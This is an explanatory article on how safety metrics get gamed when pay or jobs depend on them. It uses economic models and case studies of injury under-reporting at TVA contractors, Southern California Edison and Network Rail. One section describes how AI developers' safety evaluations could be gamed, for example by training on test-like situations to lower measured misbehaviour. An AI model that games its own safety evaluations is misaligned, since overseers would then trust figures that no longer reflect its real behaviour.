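# Gaming of safety metrics when staff pay, promotion or dismissal depends on them

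## Indicators, targets and incentives

Gaming a safety metric means making a safety number look better in ways that leave safety unchanged or make it worse. It happens where an organisation uses a count as evidence of safety, such as injuries in a factory or deaths in a province's mines, and makes an employee's pay, promotion or job depend on it. Employees sometimes respond by making the workplace safer, but they can also manipulate the count. Researchers have written about the problem since at least the 1950s, when the standard examples were Soviet production quotas. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now produce safety numbers of their own, which might be gamed in the same way.

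### From a count to a bonus

In an invented factory with 400 workers, a clerk logs every injury, and at the end of the year the log holds 12 entries. This count becomes an indicator when somebody reads it as evidence of the factory's safety, which is harder to observe. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator, in the strict sense, as a set of statistics that stands in for something nobody can measure directly, though many people use the word for any data about social conditions. Using the count as an indicator in the strict sense assumes that entries in the log and danger on the factory floor rise and fall together. That may well be true, as long as workers report their injuries and the clerk has no reason to leave any out.

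Now head office tells the factory's manager that next year's figure must be 9 or lower. The 9 is a target, a level that an indicator has to reach or stay below. The figure used to be only a record of what had happened, but now the manager also has to keep it within a limit. A tenth injury would miss the target, even though it would be no more harmful than the ninth.

Managers can hit injury targets by luck more often than people tend to expect. If injuries at a factory occur independently at a steady average of 12 a year, the factory will record 9 or fewer in about 24% of years, so a manager who did nothing would hit a target of a 25% cut that often.

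Finally, head office promises the manager £10,000 if the log closes at 9 or below. This is a staff incentive, meaning any consequence for an employee that depends on an indicator, whether pay, a performance rating, promotion, transfer or dismissal. The manager can influence the number and now has a personal stake in it. If the log stands at 9 in early December, the next entry costs the manager £10,000. This gives the manager a good reason to repair the guard on the metal press, but an equally good reason to pressure the clerk, who is probably a subordinate, not to add an entry.

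In 2004 China set "death ceilings" for workplace accidents, and an official whose province exceeded its ceiling could lose a promotion, the economist Raymond Fisman explained in the American Economic Association interview *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017). Fisman declined to call strong incentives good or bad. He advised working out in advance how the people subject to them might make work safer and how they might manipulate the measure.

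### Three ways to get a better number

Suppose the next year's log closes at 8. Leaving luck aside, there are three explanations.

The factory may be safer. The manager fitted guards to the presses, and fewer workers hurt their hands.

A manager can also improve a safety metric through effort diversion, which means moving work from unmeasured duties to measured ones without falsifying any records. For example, a maintenance crew that used to spend Fridays testing the boiler's safety valves might now spend them mopping up oil and taping down cables. Fewer people slip, but the boiler is more likely to explode. Economists have a model of how people divide their effort that predicts when this will happen. Effort diversion counts as gaming only if the neglected work mattered enough that safety as a whole failed to improve, whether or not the manager intended any harm.

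Misreporting is gaming a metric by hiding, reclassifying or inventing cases, which changes the record without changing conditions in the factory. For example, a worker breaks a finger and spends a week answering telephones, but the injury never appears in the log.

All three produce the same recorded figure of 8, and they can occur together, so the log alone is not enough to tell them apart. Compensation claims or hospital records might reveal the finger injury missing from the log, and the maintenance schedule would show how the boiler was maintained.

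The line between misreporting and accurate reporting is less clear than the definition suggests. Young (2025), in *Goodhart's law or duck shoving*, describes a surgical department that had to meet a six-month limit on waiting. When the six months ran out, the department sent its patients back to the specialist for reassessment, which restarted the clock. This is an anecdote from a personal blog, but it shows that misreporting doesn't require a false entry. The patients did see the specialist again, but the record is still misreporting because it makes one long wait look like two shorter ones.

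### Goodhart's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell and the British economist Charles Goodhart both described the general problem in the 1970s. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), they did so independently, and Campbell was first. Goodhart's version is much better known, though it is usually quoted in someone else's wording.

Goodhart's law originated in monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". According to a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography, the first reference to the law is in an earlier version of that paper, written for a conference in Sydney in July 1975.

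*Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted recollection by Goodhart, describes what prompted the law. Central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more immediate target. Each country chose the measure of its money supply that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash could account for some of that, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets.

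Goodhart reported that the chosen measure did worse than the rest. Regression to the mean doesn't explain this. Anyone who picks the best past performer out of several measures should expect some disappointment, but only because its performance tends to fall back towards the average of the others.

Goodhart's law, as he stated it, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The regularity is a relationship between two quantities. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In the invented factory, a link between logged injuries and danger could hold for twenty years and still depend on nobody's bonus being tied to the log.

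Goodhart has described the remark behind Goodhart's law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also gives two reasons why a statistical regularity fails once it is used as a target. The first is that people subject to the target change their behaviour to meet it. The second, which is often overlooked, is that the authorities who set the target often want to show that it worked, so they may go easy on manipulation when they notice it. A company's head office may have the same motive to tolerate manipulated safety figures.

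The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997) and building on work by Keith Hoskin. Her sentence is about measures in general rather than statistical relationships, and it replaces Goodhart's "tend to collapse" with "ceases". Taken literally, it means that every target ruins its measure, whereas Goodhart's sentence allows for a target that does only a little damage or takes years to do any. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) suggests that the term is now used so broadly that its meaning may be ambiguous.

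Nearly fifty years after Sydney, Goodhart helped to express the remark mathematically. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who know how a formula will score them and can, with some trouble or risk, alter the facts they submit. In a simple case, a lender's formula gives weight *b* to declared income, and an applicant whose true income is *x* can declare *x + a*. Exaggerating by *a* raises the score by *ba*, but the trouble and risk offset ½*ca*² of that gain, where *c* is larger when exaggeration is harder. The applicant's best choice is therefore *a = b/c*, which makes the score too high by *ba*, or *b*²/*c*. If income has no weight, the applicant doesn't exaggerate it. Doubling the weight doubles the exaggeration and quadruples the error in the score.

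If everyone faces the same *c*, the lender can subtract *b*²/*c* from every score and lose nothing. Applicants still exaggerate, because anyone who stopped would look worse than the rest, and their effort is wasted. But when exaggerating is easier for some people than for others, the scorer can't remove the error, according to work by Frankel and Kartik that Hennessy and Goodhart cite. A company with twenty factories is likely to have this problem, because the factory whose clerk is most willing to leave out injuries reports the fewest, and head office can't tell how many to add back.

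In the model, exaggeration never changes the real outcome. The model therefore describes only gaming and can't be used to estimate how much a bonus might actually improve safety. *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes more recent attempts to distinguish cases where pursuing a stand-in helps the true goal from cases where it does harm.

### Campbell's law

Campbell studied how to find out whether social programmes work by examining the statistics that governments use to judge them. Campbell's law consists of two laws. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell offered both as pessimistic laws for the United States at least, and described the evidence as mostly anecdotal.

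Under Campbell's law, using an indicator to make decisions tends to corrupt both the indicator and the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law covers only the first effect, but the second is worse for safety. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, illustrate both. When some American police departments came under pressure over these rates, officers could raise them by not recording complaints, which corrupts the indicator. They also treated burglars more leniently in return for confessions to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglars probably had not committed, and this damaged the justice system itself. A factory that hides injuries runs the same risk, because hazards that are never logged don't get fixed.

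Campbell thought that school achievement tests may well be valuable indicators of what pupils know under ordinary teaching. But when a school district in Texarkana paid private contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores, the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell also noted that people trusted Chicago's census figures more than its vote counts, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

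Campbell advised evaluators to judge policies and programmes and to refuse to judge individual people, partly on moral grounds and partly, Campbell admitted, out of cowardice. Administrators can sabotage an evaluation, and Campbell expected them to try if their own careers were at stake. Paying a manager according to the injury log goes against this advice, because it judges an individual. Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's.

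### Counting harm and counting precautions

An injury log counts harm that has already happened. A factory can also count precautions, such as inspections carried out, hazards fixed and workers who finished a training course. Safety professionals call counts of harm lagging indicators and counts of precautions leading indicators.

Indicators of past harm directly measure what people care about, but serious harm is rare. If a boiler explodes on average once in fifty years, a manager who stays for five years has about a 90% chance of never seeing an explosion. A bonus for explosion-free years would pay out nearly every year, however well or badly staff maintained the valves. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but a low count is poor evidence that the boiler is safe.

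Indicators of precaution provide useful data every month, and staff have far more control over them than over accidents. But using them means assuming that the precaution works. An inspector with a quota of forty inspections can meet it by rushing them. It can also be unclear whether a rise in an indicator is good or bad. If reports of hazards double, the factory may have become more dangerous, or its workers may have started looking for hazards.

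### What an AI developer can count

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers instead of rules written by a programmer. Training automatically adjusts those numbers, using many examples and much feedback, until the model's outputs score well. A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or misbehaviour and usually produces a rate or a score.

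A developer has at least four kinds of safety indicator available:

- The misbehaviour rate in tests. Testers put the model through staged situations, such as a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, and count the share of runs in which it breaks the rule.
- The success rate of attempts to misuse the model. Testers play the part of criminals, or run automated attacks, and count how often they extract help that the model should refuse to give.
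- Incidents. The developer counts the harmful events, and perhaps the near misses, that occur when people use the model in earnest.
- The time to fix a problem, usually in days from the first report to the repair.

Incidents indicate past harm, and the time to fix a problem indicates precaution. The two test rates fit neither description well. They are closer to the results of a crash test, in which engineers stage the danger and see what the car does. They are informative only if a model's behaviour in the staged case resembles its behaviour in real use. They can also be imprecise. If a model misbehaves in 3 out of 200 runs, the rate is 1.5%, but a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 4% would fit that result.

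Every one of these numbers depends on choices by staff, who pick the situations, decide what counts as misbehaviour and set how many attempts an attacker gets. Developers can also train the model on situations like those in the test, which is likely to lower the misbehaviour rate in the test whether or not the model behaves any better elsewhere. The time to fix a problem can be manipulated in the same way as the surgical waiting list, since an engineer can set the count back to zero by closing an old report and opening a new one for the same fault.

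## Why rewarding one measured task draws effort from others

The maintenance crew that stopped testing the boiler's valves so it could mop floors had limited time each week, and head office measured only some of its work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard economic model of that choice.

Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and that a bonus for one draws attention away from the rest. They used this to explain why so many people earn a fixed wage even where their employer has a good measure of output. Earlier models of incentive pay couldn't explain this. They gave the employee a single task, so the firm only had to weigh the extra work a bonus would bring against the risk to the employee of pay that depended partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils'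 test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test, and that a fixed wage would be better.

### The model in numbers

Suppose the crew puts effort *a*₁ into clearing hazards from the floor, which shows up in the injury log, and effort *a*₂ into the boiler's valves, which nobody measures. The firm pays a bonus of *b* for each unit of *a*₁. Effort costs the crew

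½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²) + 0.5*a*₁*a*₂.

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task harder than the hour before. The last term makes work on the valves more tiring the more the crew has already done on the floor, and vice versa. The crew also cares about safety for its own sake, which is worth 1 to them per unit of either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that people may enjoy working up to some limit and need a bonus only to go beyond it.

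The crew adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. That gives two first-order conditions:

- Floor: 1 + *b* = *a*₁ + 0.5*a*₂
- Valves: 1 = *a*₂ + 0.5*a*₁

The left side of each condition is the benefit of another unit of effort, and the right side is the burden of supplying it. The bonus appears only in the floor condition, but floor effort also appears in the valve condition, so when the bonus raises *a*₁, *a*₂ must fall. Solving the two conditions gives *a*₁ = ⅔ + 4*b*/3 and *a*₂ = ⅔ − 2*b*/3, until valve work reaches zero at *b* = 1.

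| Bonus *b* | Floor effort | Valve effort | Sum | Weaker of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the bonus made the factory safer depends on how the two tasks combine. If safety is the sum of the two efforts, it rises throughout, from 1.33 to 2. If safety is only as good as the weaker effort, it falls from 0.67 to zero, while the injury log looks better every year. For example, a good lock on one gate of a chemical store is little use if the other gate is open.

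The product, an intermediate case, suits work such as finding and repairing faults, where each task is worthless without the other but more of either helps. Here a small bonus improves safety somewhat, a bonus of 0.5 returns it to its starting level, and a bonus of 1 eliminates it.

### When weak or flat pay is best

The table leaves out what the effort costs the crew. Holmstrom and Milgrom include that cost, along with the employee's dislike of risky pay. With the costs in this example, and as long as the crew does some of both tasks, their formula becomes

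best bonus = (*B*₁ − 0.5*B*₂) / (1 + 0.75*rσ*²),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the firm of one more unit of floor work and of valve work, *r* is how much the crew dislikes risk, and *σ*² is the amount of luck in the injury log. If both kinds of work are worth 1 and luck plays no part, the best bonus is 0.5, only half of what the floor work is worth. If valve work is worth twice as much as floor work, the best bonus is zero.

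Measuring the floor better doesn't change that zero. A perfect injury log would remove *σ*² from the denominator, but the numerator would still be zero. So a firm can have an excellent safety indicator and still be right not to tie pay to it, because the right choice depends on how badly the firm measures everything else.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even when the worker is indifferent to risk. In their example, a builder remodels a house, and the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. An hour on either task is equally tiring, whatever the builder has already done, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. Even a small bonus for punctuality leads the builder to spend every hour on punctuality. Under a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are split, up to a comfortable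 limit, and will follow the owner's instructions. This result depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes. The boiler crew's tasks compete only half as strongly, so it took a large bonus to end valve work altogether.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, reviewed 25 years of such research and concluded that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives for their own employees, and sometimes shouldn't pay for performance at all. He gave the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. In another talk, reported by MIT Sloan, he suggested that excessive rewards for output may have led to safety compromises before the Gulf oil spill. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, begin their study of China's death ceilings from the same idea, that weak or flat rewards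 may be best when a goal is hard to observe or easy to manipulate.

The model can also treat misreporting as an activity that takes effort. The bonus rewards keeping an injury out of the log at the same rate as fitting a machine guard. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that where manipulation wastes resources, the firm should set the bonus by weighing that waste against the real work the bonus encourages.

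A firm can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it may be best to give one employee the tasks that are easiest to measure and another the tasks that are hardest. One crew could then look after the floor for a bonus while a second crew looked after the valves for a flat wage. This works only if different people can do the tasks. An employee paid by the piece can always work faster by taking less care, and the firm cannot assign speed and care to different people.

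### A bonus per unit and a bonus for crossing a line

So far the bonus has been a constant amount per unit, but the factory manager's £10,000 was a lump sum for keeping the log at 9 or below. Suppose the firm in the example pays a lump sum if floor effort reaches 1.33. Reaching that level leaves the crew worse off by 0.17 before the payment, even after it cuts valve work to 0.33. Any lump sum above 0.17 therefore produces the same efforts as a bonus of 0.5 per unit, including the same neglect of the valves, while a lump sum of 0.15 doesn't change the crew's efforts.

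The two schemes differ more when results build up over a year and employees can watch the running total. Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) studied a drug company in an emerging economy that switched between them, from a quarterly lump sum for reaching a sales quota to a commission on all sales above a lower quota. The company set the new terms so that reaching the old quota would earn the same as before. Its salespeople made visits to pharmacies, which produced sales at once, and to doctors, which mattered to the company in the long run but barely affected current sales.

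Across 458 sales territories over three years, the commission raised sales per person by about 24%. Average daily visits to pharmacies rose from 4.92 to 6.74, while visits to doctors fell from 10.08 to 7.93. Under the lump sum, sales groups that had already made their quota increased their visits to doctors, which were unrewarded, from 8.02 to 12.98. Groups that passed the quota under the commission cut their visits to doctors from 8.50 to 6.86.

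A threshold can protect unmeasured work, but only once people have passed it, and just 14% of salespeople met their quotas under the lump sum. The study compared the company before and after the switch, with no control group, so other changes over the period could explain part of the difference.

Thresholds also encourage people to move results from one period to another. Under the lump sum, sales groups that were far below the quota or already past it seem to have held sales back for the next quarter. Stanford GSB (2011) describes a study in which Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair inferred from their models that a contact lens manufacturer would raise profit by scrapping quotas, because doing so would end this gaming. At the food company H.J. Heinz, division managers got a bonus only if earnings had risen since the year before. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*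 (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) recounts how the managers delivered steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying early for services they had not yet received.

Commissions avoid this problem only if the rate stays constant. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a software vendor whose commission rate rose with sales. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal earned them the most, and the mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of revenue.

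A factory manager with 15 injuries in the log by December has already lost the £10,000 bonus, and might as well record every doubtful case now so that none is left to record in January. Paying £1,000 for each injury avoided would remove the sudden drop in pay at 9 injuries. But it would also give the manager a reason to hide the fifteenth injury, which the lump sum did not.

### Whether the tasks compete

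Effort diversion in the model comes entirely from the term 0.5*a₁*a₂. Without that term, a bonus would raise floor effort and leave valve effort at 1. If the term's sign were reversed, so that each task made the other easier, a bonus of 0.5 would raise floor effort from 2 to 2.67 and valve effort from 2 to 2.33. This is plausible, because a crew that walks the floor looking for oil may well notice a leaking valve.

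*Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (Khan, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in Pakistan in which a bonus did not seem to harm unrewarded work. Some community health workers could earn a bonus of up to 2.9% of their monthly salary for visiting more households. The share of households visited rose by 9.7 percentage points, from 35.3%, with no detectable change in other duties such as examining children and pregnant women. The workers probably had time to spare, because they had been missing almost two thirds of the households they were supposed to visit every month.

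The clearest evidence of diversion comes from factories in Fujian, China. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) offered 126 workers at five firms a quantity bonus worth about 40% of base pay. The firms inspected quality only lightly and couldn't trace a faulty clock or alarm to the worker who made it, but the researchers hired inspectors who could secretly do so. Output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%.

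Nearly all of this came from workers on a flat wage, whose output rose by 29% while their defect rate almost doubled. Workers who already earned piece rates produced only 3.7% more, and their defect rate showed no statistically significant increase. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limits. If so, a new bonus is most likely to draw effort from other tasks among staff who have never had one.

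Earlier studies found that rewarding one task drew little or no effort from others, and Hong and colleagues think this is because managers in those studies could usually see the unrewarded work. Windscreen fitters on piece rates, for instance, had to replace any faulty windscreen at their own expense. An earlier experiment with a quantity bonus in one of the same Fujian factories found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could observe quality. When an economics journal paid its referees to report on time, they reported faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, got no worse. Their comments to authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter. Whether staff neglect a task seems to depend less on whether the firm pays for it than on whether anyone can see who neglected it.

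### Letting supervisors judge

A good supervisor may still see work that no metric measures. An experienced engineer can look at a boiler and tell whether the crew has been maintaining it, even if a court would not accept that judgement as the basis for a bonus. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy propose using such judgements to correct for bad measures. At Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker known for its strong piece-rate system, about half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus that depended on management's opinion of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability.

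A court can't enforce a promise to pay a bonus that depends on someone's judgement of performance, so at the end of the year the firm can save money by claiming that the crew did badly. In Baker and colleagues' model, the firm keeps its promise only if being trusted in future is worth at least as much as the bonus. Suppose trust is worth £1,000 a year to the firm, compared with managing without it, and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year. Trust is then worth £1,000/0.10, or £10,000, and no employee should believe a promise of a larger bonus.

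If the firm gets a better indicator to base bonuses on, it can manage reasonably well without trust. If this cuts the yearly value of trust from £1,000 to £400, the largest believable bonus for unmeasured work falls to £4,000. A good enough indicator reduces that bonus to zero, even though the indicator is still imperfect and the firm would have done better to keep its word. But if the indicator is too poor to run the business on alone, a small bonus tied to it can make the relationship more valuable and so support a larger judgement-based bonus.

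Appraisal also requires a supervisor who knows the work and wants to judge it honestly. Baker and colleagues left supervisor bias for later research, but it is an obvious worry in the factory. If the engineer's own bonus depends on the injury log, he or she has little reason to mark down a crew that neglected the boiler to keep the log short. Appraisal therefore answers the case for flat pay only where the appraiser doesn't share in the bonus for the measured task.

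### Whether pay weakens personal motives

The worked example held the crew's personal motive at 1 whatever the firm paid. Many psychologists would object that a bonus turns work people care about into something they do for money. If a bonus of 0.5 also cut the motive for both tasks to 0.5, floor effort would be 1 and valve effort zero, for a total of 1, compared with 1.33 without a bonus. The break-even point is a motive of 0.75, so a bonus that cut the crew's own motive by more than a quarter would reduce safety even on the most favourable assumption about how the tasks combine.

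The evidence on this crowding out is divided. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* calls crowding out the default view in psychology and cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Weibel and colleagues, which found that financial incentives hurt performance on interesting tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis covering 40 years of research, concluded that pay and personal motivation don't necessarily work against each other. But motivation mattered less to performance when incentives were tied directly to performance. Incentives were the better predictor of the quantity of work, while motivation better predicted its quality. These are correlations, but they suggest that a firm relying on bonuses should worry most about quality, which it is also least likely to measure.

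Khan's experiment in Pakistan tested crowding out directly. Some health workers attended three monthly sessions about the purpose of their job, some could earn the bonus, and some had both. The sessions alone raised the share of households visited by 5.7 percentage points and improved the workers' performance of their other duties. Among workers with both, visits rose by 7.1 percentage points and performance of other duties improved about as much as with the sessions alone. These results suggest that the bonus did not destroy the motivation the sessions built, because workers with both did no worse than those who only attended the sessions.

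Visits rose less with both the bonus and the sessions than with the bonus alone, which added 9.7 points. Khan's explanation is that workers who had attended the sessions spent more time on mothers and children, and gave up some bonus money to do it. In the worked example, a stronger motive for both tasks raises effort on both, so the example can't explain this result. Perhaps the duties began to compete for time only once the workers had used up their spare time. In that case, a bonus much larger than 2.9% of salary might have reduced effort on the other duties.

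## How workplace injury figures are gamed

Several people make decisions about an injury before it reaches the yearly total. The injured worker decides whether to tell anyone. A supervisor decides whether the accident happened at work and whether the worker should go home, and a clerk puts the case in a category. In the United States, employers must record an injury if it needs more than first aid, or if it leads to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. A butterfly bandage counts as first aid and stitches don't, so whether a cut is recorded can depend on who treats it.

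Companies usually publish an injury rate, which is the number of recordable injuries multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a rate of 1 means roughly one recordable injury per hundred workers. A company can lower the rate by leaving out injuries or by adding hours, and investigators have documented both.

### False records at nuclear plants

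The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, hired the Shaw Group to maintain three nuclear plants and help restart a reactor. TVA paid Shaw safety bonuses that depended on its injury rates, which Shaw's safety manager, Walter Cardin, produced. According to *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, 2013), Cardin misrecorded more than 80 injuries between 2004 and 2006, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias. He lied about how the injuries had happened and how serious they were, and Shaw collected over $2.5 million in bonuses.

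TVA's inspector general spent six years on the case and obtained more than 500,000 documents. Shaw settled in 2008 by paying back twice the bonuses. Cardin testified at his trial that he didn't know the bonuses depended on his classifications, but investigators had found his own emails on the subject, and papers in his desk drawers that linked the bonuses to the injury rates. A federal court convicted him of major fraud in 2012, and in April 2013 a judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison. The sentence was longer because he had lied at the trial.

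TVA paid the money to Shaw, but rewarding the employer was enough to pressure the one employee who controlled the number. The falsification also made the plants more dangerous. Some workers testified that they had to wait for proper medical treatment or never got it. According to the prosecutor, workers became more reluctant to report injuries, and Shaw left hazards uncorrected. Campbell's law predicts this kind of wider damage.

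### Rewards for the company and for the crew

Misreporting at Southern California Edison, an electricity company, involved many more people. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the company, wanted to replace detailed regulation with financial incentives. It set a benchmark of 13.0 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, counting first-aid cases as well as recordable injuries. Edison earned a reward if its rate was more than 0.3 below the benchmark and owed a penalty if it was more than 0.3 above. The company collected $20 million for 1997 to 2000 and asked for $15 million more for later years. The CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking* (2008) gives the history.

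Employees had their own incentives. By 1999, a company bonus plan based partly on safety goals could pay a unionised worker about $3,600 a year. Some units gave safety bonuses to whole groups, or increased the bonus the longer a streak without injuries lasted. Other rewards included free meals and cinema tickets. Supervisors whose crews had many recordable injuries risked discipline, a poor evaluation or lost pay. Edison's own investigators concluded that staff and managers paid attention mainly to the company bonus plan, and less to the state's scheme.

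At a California utility, some injured employees treated themselves or saw their own doctors instead of the company's, and lost time was entered on timecards as sick leave or holiday. Supervisors advised or tolerated both practices. EHS Today's *California Utility Admits Lying about Safety Data to Win Bonuses* (2004) reports that in as many as 50 cases, supervisors tried to influence medical treatment and lied about how serious an injury was. Group bonuses made the problem worse, because a worker who reported a sprain could cost the rest of the crew money.

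Edison reported these totals to the state:

| Year | First-aid cases | Recordable injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 511 | 702 |
| 1998 | 320 | 684 |
| 1999 | 227 | 586 |
| 2000 | 174 | 457 |
| 2001 | 96 | 413 |
| 2002 | 72 | 299 |

Edison's figures are implausible. Small cuts and bruises that need only first aid should far outnumber injuries that need a doctor, yet every year Edison reported fewer of the first kind than the second. In 2002 it reported 72 first-aid cases across the whole company, leaving out 185 at its Mohave site alone.

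It is harder to say how much of the fall in recordable injuries was false. Edison's auditors found that staff had left more than 100 injuries out of the 1998 log, and counting them turned a reported 8% fall into a rise of at least 4%. For 1999 to mid-2004, Edison identified several hundred omissions on top of 3,466 reported cases. Those omissions seem too few to account for a 57% fall, so Edison may also have become safer. But the counts exclude injuries that employees treated at home, which left no record for auditors to find.

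Edison argued that the first-aid count could never have been accurate, because no company of over 12,000 people could log every plaster and ice pack. It had also undercounted first-aid cases in the years used to set the benchmark, before any reward existed. The CPUC replied that Edison had agreed to the measure and should have collected the data. But it accepted that nobody could reconstruct the true rates, so it refused to impose the maximum safety penalties its own staff wanted.

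Leaving out injuries also made Edison's later targets harder to meet, because CPUC reset the benchmark using the most recent seven years of data, to 9.8 in 2002 and 8.6 in 2003. A manager who started reporting honestly would therefore have looked worse than before.

From 1998, Edison's auditors reported the missing injuries, but they didn't know that first-aid cases counted towards the company's rewards, and Edison kept claiming them. The scheme collapsed after anonymous letters in 2003 about falsified customer satisfaction surveys led Edison to check its safety data as well. CPUC made Edison refund the $20 million in rewards it had received and give up the other $15 million. It also fined the company $30 million over both the safety and survey data. CPUC (2008) put the combined cost at $146 million.

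### Pressure without much money

Bonuses mattered much less at Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. British employers had to report major injuries, such as broken bones and amputations, and "lost-time" injuries, which left someone unable to do their normal work for more than three days. In April 2010 the rail regulator noticed that Network Rail was reporting about one lost-time injury for each major one, when it should have been reporting at least two. The company's chairman and a trade union then asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, to investigate.

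RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries in maintenance and construction projects had gone unreported over five years, or 37% to 42% of the total. It assumed a true ratio of between 2.7 and 3 lost-time injuries for each major one. British construction firms reported a ratio of only about 2. If that ratio held for Network Rail's projects, their shortfall would be roughly half as large, although construction firms probably under-report as well.

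Better evidence comes from the period after Network Rail reminded its staff and contractors of the rules in 2010. The database recorded 835 minor injuries in one six-period stretch and 801 in the same stretch a year later, but the share classed as reportable rose from 3.8% to 10.2%. The work is unlikely to have suddenly produced so many more serious sprains while the total number of injuries fell slightly, so some reportable injuries had probably been classed as non-reportable before the reminder.

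RSSB found some honest misunderstanding and much more deliberate avoidance. Managers and contractors kept injuries out of the figures in several ways:

- They paid injured staff to come back on light duties, so that nobody recorded an absence of more than three days. The law asked what the person was able to do, and turning up for work made no difference to that.
- They put a back or knee injury down to a condition the worker already had, even where an accident at work had set it off.
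- They told staff that they would not enter an accident reported more than 24 hours late. A sprain can take longer than that to become disabling.
- They moved hours worked from one project's books to another's, which lowered the second project's accident rate without touching its accidents.

Workers also hid injuries. Some kept working while injured, with help from colleagues. Others who were hurt just before a few rostered days off recovered at home without reporting the injury.

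Contractors' injuries formally counted towards Network Rail's injury rate, but contracting out the work made them harder to track. People on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, did perhaps 80% of the contract staff's work. Three days after an accident, such a worker might be on another company's site or at home unpaid, and nobody would know whether they were fit for normal duties. Many feared they would get no more shifts if they reported an accident. An earlier study had compared eight contractors' own records with the industry's main database and found that only 33% of the 3,316 incidents were in the database, though most should have been.

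Network Rail generally didn't tie bonuses directly to the accident rate, and RSSB concluded that money had not been a significant driver. But four track-renewal contractors shared a pot of up to £1 million according to their ranking on a scorecard. The accident rate carried 6% of the marks, and dropping one place could cost a contractor perhaps £100,000. Contractors also believed, with some reason, that a high accident rate could lose them work.

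Inside Network Rail, the pressure came from certificates and a league table that ranked 40 maintenance units by points. In 2009/10 a unit lost 50 points for a lost-time injury but could regain them by writing a good report on the accident. If the injury ended a run of nearly 365 days without one, the unit also missed out on a certificate, worth 4,300 points to an average unit of 430 people. The league table counted towards unit managers' annual assessments, and the bottom ten managers had to explain themselves to a director. When Network Rail recalculated the table without the injury scores, one unit dropped from 29th to 38th.

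Line managers had to travel to head office in London after every reportable accident, and many took it as a reprimand. Staff noticed that some senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from how the injured man was to how long he would be off work. Front-line workers told RSSB that they paid little attention to the league table but worried about losing overtime, getting bad shifts or being first in line for redundancy if they "rocked the boat". The interviewees were not a random sample, and many had come forward through a confidential telephone line, so RSSB's review can't establish how common each practice was.

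The review led to recommendations but no penalties. For 2010/11, Network Rail took injuries and injury-free days out of the league table and kept ten measures of precautions. Such measures can also be gamed. According to RSSB, one unit under the old rules collected a pile of hypodermic needles and claimed points for each one as a separate hazard removed.

### How common the incentives are

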